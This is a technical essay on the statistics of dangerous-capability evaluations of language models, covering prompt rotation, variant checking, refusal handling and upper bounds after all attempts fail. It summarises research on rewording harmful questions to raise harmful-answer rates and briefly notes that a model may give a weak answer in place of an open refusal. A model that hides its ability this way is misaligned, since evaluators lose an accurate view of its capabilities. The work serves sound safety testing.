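Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove a theorem comparing many attempts using one prompt with the same number of attempts using varied prompts, over a whole set of tasks. Varying the prompts does not help on tasks that none of them can solve. The theorem has two conditions. First, on every task that at least one prompt can solve, changing the prompt must alter the chance of failure by some minimum amount on average. Second, no prompt in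 the collection, used alone, may do much worse than the original.

If both conditions hold, the share of unsolved tasks falls faster with varied prompts than with one repeated prompt as attempts increase. It also levels off no higher, because the only tasks left are those that no prompt in the collection can solve. The evaluator still has to check whether the first condition holds, because it assumes that the prompts differ in the ways that make rotation useful.

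The theorem implies that prompts that hardly differ bring little benefit, but prompts that stray too far from the task make each attempt less likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding five kinds of text to maths and programming questions and generating 40 solutions with GPT-4o-mini. The additions were baking tips, general advice on studying or problem-solving, ideas for solving the question, restatements of it, and exact copies of it. Ideas for solving the question worked best. Baking tips and exact copies did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

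They then tried solution ideas on a larger scale, making 100 attempts per question with GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer.

| Benchmark | Same prompt each time | Ideas from GPT-4o-mini itself | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (200 multiple-choice questions) | 78.5 | 83.5 | 87.0 |
| MATH (100 problems) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
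| HumanEval (164 programming problems) | 90.9 | 93.3 | 95.1 |

The MMLU-Pro gain is weak evidence of ability, because a model that merely spreads its guesses over more options on a multiple-choice test is more likely to hit the right one. The last column tests an upgrade rather than an equivalent variant, because ideas from other models are outside help. The remaining evidence is the middle column for MATH and HumanEval, where GPT-4o-mini's own ideas helped it solve three more problems out of 100 on MATH and four more out of 164 on HumanEval.

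Telling the model how to work had a larger effect on MBPP, a set of 399 basic programming problems. Randomly chosen instructions, such as to write in a functional style, write the tests first or optimise for speed, raised the share of problems solved within 100 attempts from 82.1% to 89.9% and made the programs less alike. Assigning the model a random role, such as "innovator" or "perfectionist", gave 82.6%, and adding lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" gave 81.6%.

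These gains could come from better prompts rather than from variety. An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps separate the two. On HumanEval, they gave GPT-4o-mini either one idea per problem, reused for every attempt, or a pool of 50 or 100 ideas. The single idea did noticeably worse even though all the prompts contained an idea, so variety itself seems to have helped.

The experiment with five kinds of text suggests that changing the approach helps more than changing the words, but that experiment added the restatement to the original question. When Wang and colleagues *replaced* the question with a rephrased version, rephrasing helped at least as much as changing the approach. The next table shows the relative improvement in HumanEval pass@10 over repeating the original prompt.

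| Model | Rephrased question | Instructions on approach plus solution ideas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The rephrasing figures are for the best of three methods: rewriting by the model itself, by another model or by a group of models. Choosing the best method after seeing the results makes rephrasing look somewhat better than it is. Translating the question into Chinese and back raised GPT-4o-mini's pass@10 by 5.7%. The advantage of new approaches over new wording is therefore uncertain and may depend on the benchmark and the number of attempts.

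Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models gain less from varied prompts. On HumanEval, ideas from four models raised pass@100 by 5.9% for Qwen2.5 7B but only 2.0% for the 72B version. But the larger model had little room to improve. The ideas cut its unsolved problems from 6 to 3, a similar proportion to the 7B model's drop from 15 to 6. The results did fit the conclusion when each model used only its own ideas, with unsolved problems falling from 15 to 7 for the 7B model and staying at 6 for the 72B model. On the harder APPS problems, varied prompts improved the pass@100 of Claude Sonnet 4, the newest model they tested, by up to 7.4%.

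### Raising the temperature instead

An evaluator can also get more varied attempts from a single prompt by raising the temperature. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini at five temperatures from 0 to 1.4. Higher temperatures generally improved the results of repeating one prompt, and varying the prompt improved them further at each temperature. The best result with varied instructions was 2.6% above the best result with repetition, or about four of the 164 problems. The best result with varied solution ideas was 1.3% above it, or about two problems.

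Most of their other experiments used a temperature of 0.6, which may be too low for a fair test of repetition. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature rises with the number of attempts, so a higher temperature might also have produced some of the gains from varied prompts. Dalal and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for both designs.

Raising the temperature is a poor way to correct for a prompt that strongly favours a wrong interpretation of the task. Suppose the model's first step can follow either the right interpretation or a wrong one, and at temperature 1 it follows the right one 0.1% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1.4 increases this to about 0.7%, but it also makes the model more likely to choose poor options at every later step. Clearer wording could make the right interpretation the most likely one without making those later errors more likely.

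### How attempts come to fail in the same way

Dalal and colleagues illustrate how wording can lead a model to repeat the same mistake. They wrote two school mathematics problems that reduce to the same equations, one about two ships crossing 480 miles of sea and the other about two caterpillars eating 480 leaves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the caterpillar problem 96% of the time but the ship problem only 69%, often failing because it made an algebra mistake when moving a term to the other side of an equation.

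Dalal and colleagues took the beginning of a failed solution to the ship problem, stopping about 50 tokens before the mistake, when every step was still correct. They reworded it to be about leaves and caterpillars and had Claude continue from there. Claude's success rate on the caterpillar problem fell from 96% to 36%, and most failures involved the same algebra mistake. The researchers hypothesize that the model commits early to one of several valid routes, that some routes carry a higher risk of a later mistake, and that the wording influences which route it takes. The experiment used a single hand-made example.

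If early choices matter this much, showing a model its failed attempt could make the next one less independent. Verma (2026) found this effect in small code-writing models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, tried 378 programming tasks and had up to eight retries after a failure. Some retries repeated the original prompt unchanged, while others added the failed program, with or without the test results.

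| Retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Plus failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Plus failed program and test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Plus failed program, test results and a request to diagnose the failure | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

With the original prompt, 2% to 14% of retries produced a program almost identical to the previous one. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% did. The attempts became more alike even though the prompt changed with each retry. Much stronger models may behave differently, since the penalty had nearly vanished by 7 billion parameters. Still, an evaluator whose scaffold feeds failures back to the model shouldn't assume that the retries are independent.

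### When the most common answer counts

All these comparisons count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That suits capture-the-flag challenges, where a user can submit each answer and see whether it works, but not tasks where the user can't check the answer. In those cases, the user might ask several times and trust the most common answer, a method called majority voting.

Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain from varied prompts on MATH when they selected answers by majority vote. Varied prompts can also make majority voting worse. Suppose one prompt produces the right answer 40% of the time and the most common wrong answer 35% of the time. With enough attempts, majority voting will pick the right answer. If rotating through several prompts changes these figures to 35% and 40%, it will pick the wrong one, even though ten attempts still have a 99% chance of including the right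 answer.

Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, are more positive about voting. They gave 12 open models mathematics problems, varying the order of the worked examples, the wording of the question or the language, and took the most common answer. This usually beat a single answer to the standard prompt. For Qwen2.5 7B, voting over the original question and four ways of rewriting it raised accuracy on 500 competition problems from 63.6% to 72.4%.

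However, five attempts have an obvious advantage over one. Lai and colleagues also compared varying the language with making the same number of repeated attempts in English. Varying the language did slightly worse for Llama 3.1 but better for Qwen2.5 once there were at least 16 attempts.

With the rewritten questions, a few bad variants also lowered the accuracy of a vote. Qwen2.5 72B scored 63.2% on the original competition problems, 23.8% when it saw only its own rewritten version, and 74.0% when it rewrote and solved each problem in one go. Voting over all five versions gave 67.0%, below the best single version, because the weak versions pulled the result down. If one correct attempt had been enough to count a problem as solved, the weak versions would only have wasted some of the attempts.

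## How should variants be made, checked and scheduled?

A weak variant only wastes attempts, but a faulty one can make the results misleading. Every model will fail a variant that omits a fact the task requires, and a model may pass one that gives away part of the solution without having the ability being tested. Evaluators can avoid many of these faults by deciding what variants may change before writing any.

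### What may change and what may not

An equivalent variant has to be about as hard as the original, and Dalal and colleagues leave that judgment to an expert. Messing requires all variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. In an agent test, the permitted tools and the limits on steps, time and tokens also have to stay the same.

| Part | Change that keeps the task the same | Change that makes it a different test |
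|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Uses headings instead of plain paragraphs | Splits names inside code that the model must continue |
| Wording | Uses other words or another order | Drops a necessary fact or adds a missing one |
| Backstory | Turns a stone pathway into a spaceship corridor | Tells a story that suggests the method |
| System prompt | Describes the model's role differently | Forbids an action that the solution needs |
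| Suggested strategy | Recommends a general habit, such as planning first | Describes a step from the reference solution |
| Scaffold | Rearranges the same resources | Adds tools, steps or memory |

Suggested strategies are the hardest to classify, because even a harmless-looking instruction can change what a model does. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) tested whether models abandon a correct answer when a user proposes a wrong one. Asking the model to verify the question independently made it choose the wrong answer 17.4 percentage points less often. An evaluator who adds such an instruction to half of the variants is testing the instruction's effect as well as the effect of wording. It is safer to combine each strategy with several wordings and report results separately for each strategy.

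Clarifications cause a similar problem. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), clearer task instructions improved the agents' performance. A rewrite that removes an ambiguity is therefore not equivalent to the original, even if both describe the same goal. If a clarification helps, the evaluator should write all the variants from the clearer text.

### Ways of making variants

Hand-written variants give the evaluator the most control, but they are slow to produce and one author tends to write in one style. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) expanded a few hand-written prompts into a larger set. For a news-sorting task, they wrote four prompts and had GPT-3 paraphrase them using seven differently worded requests, which brought the total to 23. They then translated these into other languages and back into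 English, which produced 108.

Back-translation takes little effort but can garble meaning. To limit this, Gonen and colleagues started with eight languages close to English and added eight more only when they needed more prompts. For some tasks, they also required the prompts to keep certain words, such as the source word and the name of the target language in a translation task. Testers can apply the same rule to file names, network addresses and numbers in a capability test.

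A model can also write new prompts from a description of the task. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi and colleagues compared three ways of using GPT-3.5 Turbo:

- asking it to rephrase an existing instruction;
- asking it to describe the task first and then write instructions, all in one go;
- splitting that process into three separate requests.

Human annotators checked about 5,000 of the paraphrases and judged between 79% and 96% of them correct, depending on the method and the benchmark. No method was best on both benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that nobody needs to check such paraphrases by hand. That may be reasonable when a study averages over some 200 paraphrases per task, but a capability test may use only 20. If 84% were correct, as on the harder benchmark, about three of the 20 would be faulty.

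Templates avoid many of these errors because software fills in the blanks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes a test suite with templates such as "Send $<amount> to <recipient>". Each template comes with its own code for checking the result, and software tests whether a given set of values is feasible with the app's data. But the sentences all have the same structure, so templates reveal little about the effect of wording. New values can also change the difficulty. For example, sending money to Bob is harder if the address book contains two Bobs.

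For longer tasks, a model can rewrite the whole problem, including the backstory. Dalal and colleagues did this, and had the model title each variant to stop it from returning to the same ideas. For programming problems, they discarded any variant whose title duplicated an earlier one. For capture-the-flag tasks, they listed all previous themes and software designs in the next request and banned their reuse. They warn that the method may not help when the task description is short, because the variants may be too similar.

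### Paraphrases in one style

A hundred paraphrases by one model may include far fewer than a hundred distinct ways of asking. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared human and automatic paraphrases of reasoning problems and found that the human ones varied more in vocabulary and sentence structure. On all but one of the datasets, models were more consistent on the automatic paraphrases, so a test that used only those would have understated the effect of wording. But the automatic paraphrases kept the meaning 3 to 4% more often, according to an automatic check.

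Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a model may also make questions easier, either because they standardise the language or because models do better on text written by models. If so, the small effect of paraphrasing in their results is weak evidence of how a model would respond to people's own wording.

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that unconstrained paraphrases differ from the way real users write. They address this by requesting one specific kind of change at a time, such as a more formal style, a switch between active and passive voice, or features of African American English. An evaluator can also take seeds from several people with different backgrounds, then have more than one model expand them.

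Paraphrasing can also lower accuracy. In *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Mistral 7B rewrote the prompts it would later answer. Its accuracy at judging whether sentences were grammatical fell from 62% to 39%. On one news-sorting task, average accuracy fell from 85% to 77%, and the standard deviation across prompts rose from 3 to 17 points. On two other tasks, accuracy rose by a few points.

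The rewritten prompts still scored between 86 and 90 out of 100 on an automatic measure of similarity to the originals. The accuracy figures can't show whether the bad rewrites lost part of the meaning or used wording that didn't suit the model. An evaluator has to know which, because only a rewrite that keeps the meaning belongs in the test.

### Checking that variants are equivalent

Similarity scores are poor at catching small changes that matter. *What Makes a Good Paraphrase* (2023) gives a German example in which a paraphrase changed "millions" to "hundred". The paraphrase looked acceptable based on its automatic scores, but human reviewers rated its overall quality at only 0.10. A simple search for the required words and numbers would have caught the mistake.

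If the task has a reference solution, software can run it on every variant, as Dalal and colleagues did with their attack scripts. This check requires a correct solution that software can run. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) had to drop some published challenges from a similar experiment because the supplied solution had a bug or wasn't a program.

A working solution shows that a variant can be solved, but not that it is as hard as the original. Honarvar and colleagues made 24 versions of each of 16 challenges by automatically changing the source code that the model had to read. They used the reference solutions to confirm that the versions were still solvable, then ran each of 13 model configurations five times on every version. The average score was 96% on versions with renamed variables and added comments, 64% on versions with comments, useless loops, conditions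 and functions all added, and 28% on versions where a separate tool had encrypted the text strings and compressed the code. An attack script doesn't have to read the code, so it works equally well on all of these versions.

A reference solution can't reveal that the instructions lack a necessary detail, because it already contains whatever its author knew. Someone has to read each variant as the model will see it, and ideally try to solve it without having seen the original.

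Dalal and colleagues asked security experts to mark any variant that seemed easier or harder and to explain why. The experts rejected only three variants, and models succeeded on those about as often as on the rest. Dalal and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts were cautious. Three rejections are weak evidence, but the result also suggests that experts can't easily tell which variants will be harder for a model. They are better able to spot hints and missing details.

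Two reviewers will also disagree about some variants. Awuni and colleagues had two native speakers review each of 36 prompts in six African languages. The reviewers agreed on whether to accept or revise 29 of them. Some faults were grammatical, but others would have changed the experiment, such as wording that expressed more certainty than intended or implied that the user's proposed answer was wrong. The researchers settled the disagreements before running any models.

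That order matters in a capability test because an evaluator who looks for faults only in variants with unusual results will be choosing variants partly by their results. Removing the variants that a model fails would hide some of the sensitivity that rotation is supposed to measure. The evaluator should still recheck successes, because an overlooked hint can produce one, but should judge the prompt by the rules set in advance.

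Automatic checks can reduce the number of variants people have to read. Chataigner and colleagues used software to test whether each paraphrase followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural, then compared the results with human labels. People agreed with 93% of the software's acceptances for changes to a formal style, but only 43% for changes between active and passive voice. An evaluator should measure this agreement for each kind of change before relying on the software.

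A language model can also act as a judge. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), researchers first had people check rewrites in African American English. Finally, they asked GPT-4o three times whether each rewrite was valid, and inspected by hand those it rejected all three times. This rule saves work but is lenient. If a judge has an independent 70% chance of noticing a certain fault on each check, it will reject the variant on all three only 34% of the time. Inspecting every variant with at least one rejection would catch the fault 97% of the time, but would also raise more false alarms.

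### How many runs per variant?

Writing and checking variants costs money that the evaluator could have spent on runs. The best split depends on the aim. Suppose first that the evaluator wants to estimate the average success rate over all equivalent variants of one task. Let c_v be the cost of making and checking a variant and c_r the cost of a run. With k variants and m runs of each, the total cost is

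k(c_v + m·c_r).

If V is the variance of a single outcome and ρ is again the share of it that comes from differences between variants, the variance of the estimated average is

(V/k) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Messing's general variance formula reduces to this form for a single task and model. Multiplying the cost by the variance cancels k and gives

V × [ρ·c_v + (1 − ρ)·c_r + ρ·m·c_r + (1 − ρ)·c_v/m].

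The best m makes this product as small as possible, because it then gives the lowest variance for a given cost. Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m = √[(c_v/c_r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

The budget doesn't appear in the formula. A larger budget should therefore go on more variants, with the same number of runs for each.

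In the earlier example, 5% of wordings succeeded 20% of the time and the rest never did, so ρ was 0.19. If a variant costs as much as ten runs, the best number of runs per variant, m, is √(10 × 0.81/0.19), or about 6.5, so the evaluator should make six or seven. The table compares other choices for a budget equal to the cost of 340 runs.

| Runs per variant | Variants | Total runs | Effective sample size | Chance of at least one success |
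|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 26% |
| 4 | 24 | 96 | 61 | 51% |
| 7 | 20 | 140 | 65 | 55% |
| 14 | 14 | 196 | 56 | 50% |
| 330 | 1 | 330 | 5 | 5% |

Anything from four to 14 runs per variant gives nearly the same precision, so the evaluator needs only a rough idea of ρ. An evaluator who thought ρ was 0.05 would choose 14 runs per variant and lose only about a seventh of the effective sample size.

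A smaller ρ calls for more runs per variant. At 0.03, roughly the value implied by the experiments of Dalal and colleagues, the formula gives 18. If variants are free, it gives zero, which in practice means one run each, because replacing a repeated run with a new variant adds no cost and can only reduce the variance. With ρ at 0.19, one run each is still best as long as a variant costs less than about half a run. That may be realistic for machine-made paraphrases of a long agent task, but not if an expert has to review each one.

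Messing used MMLU to compare ways of splitting a test budget among questions, prompts and repeats. One design used a single prompt and asked every question three times. Another used a small pilot to decide whether to add questions, prompts or repeats. With the same budget, the three-repeat design had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the pilot-based design. The pilot-based design added questions until none were left, then added prompts. With larger budgets, its error fell to about half that of a design that asked each question once with a single prompt. A capability test of one dangerous task has no more questions to add, so adding variants is the natural choice from the start.

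If an evaluator finishes all runs of one variant before starting the next, a temporary server fault may look like the effect of a bad prompt. Mixing the runs of all variants in random order spreads such faults across them.

### Why a pilot needs repeated runs

One run per variant can't reveal ρ. If 20 variants get one run each and ten succeed, every variant might have a 50% success rate, which would make ρ zero. Equally, ten variants might always succeed and ten never, which would make ρ one. A second run distinguishes these cases, because two runs of the same variant would agree half the time in one and always in the other. For an average success rate μ,

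chance that two runs agree = 1 − 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ).

If μ is 50% and two runs of the same variant agree for 60% of variants, the estimate of ρ is 0.2. With 20 variants and two runs of each, the standard error is also about 0.2, so the estimate is rough. More variants or more runs of each would make the estimate more precise.

### Searching for the best variant

An evaluator looking for the most capable behaviour shouldn't give every variant the same number of runs. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different measures for different purposes, such as average performance for judging robustness and performance with the best prompt for a developer who will build a product around that prompt. Performance with the best prompt is also the relevant measure for an inability argument.

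A sensible search starts with a few runs of many variants and gives more runs to those that look promising. In the example with ρ at 0.19, testing 60 wordings three times each has a 77% chance of producing at least one success. The evaluator can then give ten more runs to every wording that succeeded. If nothing succeeds, the evaluator can favor wordings that led to partial progress, such as those where the model found the flaw in a program but failed to exploit it.

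A prompt's perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for the model to predict, may help to decide which variants to try first, but it isn't reliable enough to rule any out. Gonen and colleagues found that models usually do better with low-perplexity prompts, and choosing prompts this way raised accuracy by about 2 points on average. When Liu and colleagues applied the same method to Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 68% to 74% on one news-sorting task but fell from 62% to 43% on the grammar task.

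The winner of a search will usually look better than it is. Suppose 20 variants all succeed 20% of the time and each gets ten runs. The best observed success rate will average about 45% by luck alone. In Messing's general formula, this inflation equals the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, where K is the number of candidates. Messing also recounts a real case, in which a developer privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the top score.

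The remedy is to run the winning prompt again and estimate its success rate from the new runs alone. If it succeeds in 11 of 50 new runs, the estimated rate is 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 36%. To claim that the prompt also works on similar tasks, the evaluator needs to retest it on new ones.

If the task can't be solved by guessing and the variant contains no hint, one flag captured during the search shows that the model can solve the task, even if it captures none in the retest. The retest measures how often the model succeeds.

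### Counting refusals and crashes separately

Some runs end without a real attempt at the task because the model refuses, the software crashes, or the grader can't read the output. Wording can change how often this happens without changing what the model can do. Suppose one variant gets two successes and 18 failed tries in 20 runs, while another gets one success, nine failed tries and ten refusals. Their success rates are 10% and 5% across all runs, but both are 10% when refusals are excluded. Counting the refusals as ordinary failures would make it look as if the second wording had made the task harder.

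Counting refusals and crashes as failed tries makes a set of failures look more informative than it is. If a hundred runs include 50 refusals and crashes and 50 failed tries, the 95% upper bound on the success rate when the model tries is 5.8%, not the 2.95% that a hundred failed tries would give. The higher figure is the right one to use when arguing that the model can't do the task, because someone else may find a wording that the model doesn't refuse.

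Deleting the other runs can also mislead. If crashes happen mainly during long searches, deleting those runs removes the harder attempts and makes performance look better. Awuni and colleagues kept empty answers in their data as a separate category and checked how much the missing results could change their conclusions. The evaluator can repeat a run that crashed because of a server fault, since the fault is unrelated to the task. Repeating runs won't help when the whole set-up is broken. Honarvar and colleagues discarded all their results for one configuration of DeepSeek V3.2 because a bug in its tool calls had made them invalid.

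Malformed output is the most ambiguous case. If the model found the flag but put it in the wrong field, it had the ability and was scored incorrectly. If it wrote a broken program because it didn't understand the task, it failed. The evaluator has to read at least a sample of these runs to tell which happened. The evaluator should also report the success rate both as a share of all runs and as a share of genuine attempts.

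## What upper bound follows when every attempt fails?

Suppose an evaluator excludes refusals and crashes and is left with a hundred genuine attempts, all failures. The usual error bar is useless here because the standard formula calculates its width from the observed success rate, which gives a width of zero when a model gets every answer wrong (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). The exact upper bound for independent attempts avoids this problem and is 2.95% after a hundred failures. Which success rate this bound applies to depends on how the evaluator chose the prompts.

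### Three claims

An evaluator could be making a claim about any of these rates:

- the *tested-prompt rate*, which is the success rate with the one prompt and scaffold that the evaluator ran;
- the *population average*, which is the mean success rate over a stated population of variants, such as all the wordings that competent evaluators would write;
- the *best-variant rate*, which is the success rate with the best variant that a skilled user would find.

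If one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the success rate is probably 0% for the tested prompt, 1% on average across all the wordings and 100% for the best one.

Researchers already use several measures of this kind. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) lists average-case, worst-case and best-case performance over paraphrases, and quantile estimates across templates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for harmful outputs. Its "aggregate risk" is the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when each of n queries is answered once. If the queries are a random sample, this risk depends, for a given n, only on the average probability of a harmful answer across the population of queries. Its "worst-query risk" is the highest probability of a harmful answer among the n queries.

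Arguing that a model can't do a task requires an upper bound on its success rate with the best variant. A bound on the rate for the tested prompt is enough only for a product with one locked prompt. The population average is the success rate if many people each tried an ordinary wording once, and it is the only one of the three rates that rotating variants across attempts can bound directly.

### The worst case for the population average

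Suppose the evaluator draws V variants independently at random from the population and makes m attempts with each. As before, p_v is the success rate of variant v and μ is the population average. The chance that every attempt fails is

[average of (1 − p_v)^m]^V.

Since 1 − p_v is never more than 1, multiplying it by itself can't make it larger, so (1 − p_v)^m is at most 1 − p_v. The average of 1 − p_v over the population is 1 − μ. Therefore

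chance that every attempt fails ≤ (1 − μ)^V.

If μ were above 1 − 0.05^(1/V), the right-hand side would be below 5%. The 95% upper bound on the population average is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/V).

This is the formula Carter and Woolson derive for independent patients, with the number of variants replacing the number of patients. It no longer depends on m, the number of attempts per variant.

| Design | Bound on the population average | Bound on the average over the wordings tested | Bound for any one tested wording |
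|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 attempts | 95% | 2.95% | 2.95% |
| 10 wordings, 10 attempts each | 26% | 2.95% | 26% |
| 20 wordings, 5 attempts each | 14% | 2.95% | 45% |
| 100 wordings, 1 attempt each | 2.95% | 2.95% | 95% |

All four designs provide the same amount of information about the tested wordings as a group, but they differ in how far the result extends to untested wordings. When evaluators test more wordings, they learn less about each one.

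In the worst case, each variant either always works or never does, so repeating it after the first attempt adds no information. If 26% of variants always work, ten randomly chosen variants will all fail about 5% of the time, however many times the evaluator runs each one.

V has to count independent draws. If an evaluator writes five prompts and a model turns each into 20 paraphrases, whether a paraphrase succeeds may depend entirely on the prompt it came from. In that case V is 5 and the bound is 45%, even though the evaluator tested a hundred wordings. Likewise, a hundred wordings tested in one scaffold count as one draw from the population of scaffolds.

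### Tighter bounds from an assumption about ρ

On a hard task, few wordings are likely to work every time, so the worst case is usually too pessimistic. An evaluator can get a tighter bound by making an assumption about how success rates vary.

The usual choice is the *beta-binomial model*. It assumes that the variants' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that attempts with the same variant are independent. *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions* (Takeshita and Suzuki, 2020) applies it to laboratories that run the same yes-or-no test with different sensitivities. Bowyer and colleagues use it to simulate benchmarks that ask several questions about each passage of text. In their version, a number d controls how closely the success rates cluster around the average. The intraclass correlation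 ρ is 1/(1 + d), so d = 4 gives ρ = 0.2.

Under this model, the chance that m attempts with one random variant all fail is the product of

1 − μ × d/(d + i)

for i from 0 to m − 1. With d = 4, the first attempt succeeds with probability μ. If it fails, the variant is more likely to be a bad one, and the second attempt succeeds with probability 0.8μ. After 99 failures, the chance of success on the hundredth attempt is only about 0.04μ. To find the bound, the evaluator raises the product to the power V, sets it equal to 0.05 and solves for μ numerically.

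The next table gives the results for ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03. The first is close to the value in the earlier example, where 5% of wordings succeed 20% of the time. The second is roughly what the experiments by Dalal and colleagues imply. The "any shape" columns assume the same ρ but not a beta distribution.

| Design | No assumption | ρ = 0.2, any shape | ρ = 0.2, beta | ρ = 0.03, any shape | ρ = 0.03, beta |
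|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 attempts | 95% | 79% | 21% | 36% | 6.4% |
| 10 wordings, 10 attempts each | 26% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 20 wordings, 5 attempts each | 14% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 100 wordings, 1 attempt each | 2.95% | 2.95% | 2.95% | 2.95% | 2.95% |

For a single wording, the bound depends mostly on the assumption that success rates follow a beta distribution. With ρ at 0.2, that assumption gives a bound of 21%, but another population of wordings with the same ρ could have an average success rate of 79%. In that population, 95% of wordings succeed 83% of the time and the other 5% never do, so an evaluator who picks one wording has a 5% chance of seeing a hundred failures because the wording never works. With 20 wordings, the shape of the distribution hardly matters, and an assumption about ρ alone lowers the bound from 14% to 4.4%.

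Since a hundred failures can't show whether the assumption about ρ is right, an evaluator who reports 4.4% should give the 14% as well.

Putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent attempts gives only a rough upper bound. *UpSkill* (2026) uses the same discount for correlated attempts and describes it as crude. With ρ at 0.2, a hundred attempts with one wording have an effective sample size of 4.8, so the formula gives a bound of 46%. That is more than twice the figure from the beta-binomial model, but far below the 79% possible in another population with the same ρ.

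### What the best design leaves open

If a hundred random wordings are each tried once and all fail, the bound is the lowest in the table and requires no assumption about ρ. But 3% of wordings could still work every time. If so, someone who tried a hundred wordings from the same population would have about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and could keep reusing it.

The upper bound is higher for wordings that work only some of the time. A wording with a 20% success rate fails a single attempt 80% of the time, so a hundred failures, each with a different wording, are consistent with up to 15% of wordings being that good. If the hundred attempts are instead split across 20 wordings, with five attempts each, the bound is 21%.

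The best wording can succeed far more often than a typical one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful questions and estimated the probability that several open models would give a harmful answer. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewrite. To estimate such small probabilities, they sampled from an altered, less cautious version of each model and corrected for the alteration.

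The experiment measured whether models were willing to give harmful answers, and willingness may well depend more on wording than ability does. Willingness still matters for capability tests, because a model may give a weak answer to a dangerous task instead of openly refusing, and a grader will record that answer as a failure.

Jones and colleagues estimate the best-variant rate from a sample. They measure each query's probability p of producing the harmful output and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the highest score in a much larger set. They tested this by using at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the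 true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

The method doesn't work when every attempt fails, because the estimated success rate of every variant is zero and there is no line to fit. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using the probability the model assigned to one particular harmful text. That approach rarely suits long agent tasks, because they rarely have a single text that counts as success.

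### The case for one well-tuned prompt

One could object that rotating prompts measures the wrong success rate, because a determined misuser won't pick a wording at random. On this view, the evaluator should find the best possible prompt and use it for all hundred attempts. If no other prompt does better, the 2.95% upper limit on the tested prompt's success rate also applies to the best variant's.

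Kaur gives a calculation that favours strong elicitation. Suppose a procedure produces a harmful result 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't. One failure then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A passive benchmark that produces harm in 0.1% of attempts with a dangerous model and 0.05% with an acceptable one would need about 4,400 failures to reduce the odds as much. A few attempts with an excellent procedure can therefore provide more evidence than thousands with a poor one.

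The 90% is the weak point because the evaluator has to assume it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something in the tuned prompt makes this model fail every time, and that a model without the ability always fails. A capable model would then fail every attempt at least 10% of the time. Failures with that prompt can therefore reduce the odds that the model has the ability by at most a factor of ten, however many attempts the evaluator makes.

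This risk is realistic because evaluators often tune a prompt on earlier models or easier tasks, and the best prompt can differ between models. If the model never succeeds on the task itself, the evaluator has no successes to tune the prompt with.

The evaluator can split the attempts between the tuned prompt and its variants. Suppose 50 attempts with the tuned prompt fail, and so does one attempt with each of 50 random variants of it. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the tuned prompt's success rate and the average rate over its variants are both at most 5.8%. If either were higher, the chance of a hundred failures would be below 5%. Splitting the attempts protects against a quirk in the tuned prompt, but the bound is about twice as high as it would be if all 100 attempts had used that prompt and failed. It also doesn't limit the best-variant rate, because an untried variant could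 succeed every time.

### The bound covers only the population sampled

A bound on the population average applies only to the population the evaluator drew from. If a model wrote the variants, that population is the prompts this model tends to write when asked for paraphrases. These prompts are not a random sample of what users would type, and model-written paraphrases tend to be more alike than human ones.

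The writing model may also leave out the most dangerous questions. Angell and colleagues began with 313 harmful questions and chose Grok 3 to rewrite them because it refused less often than comparable models. It still refused to paraphrase four biosecurity questions, so the experiment used the other 309.

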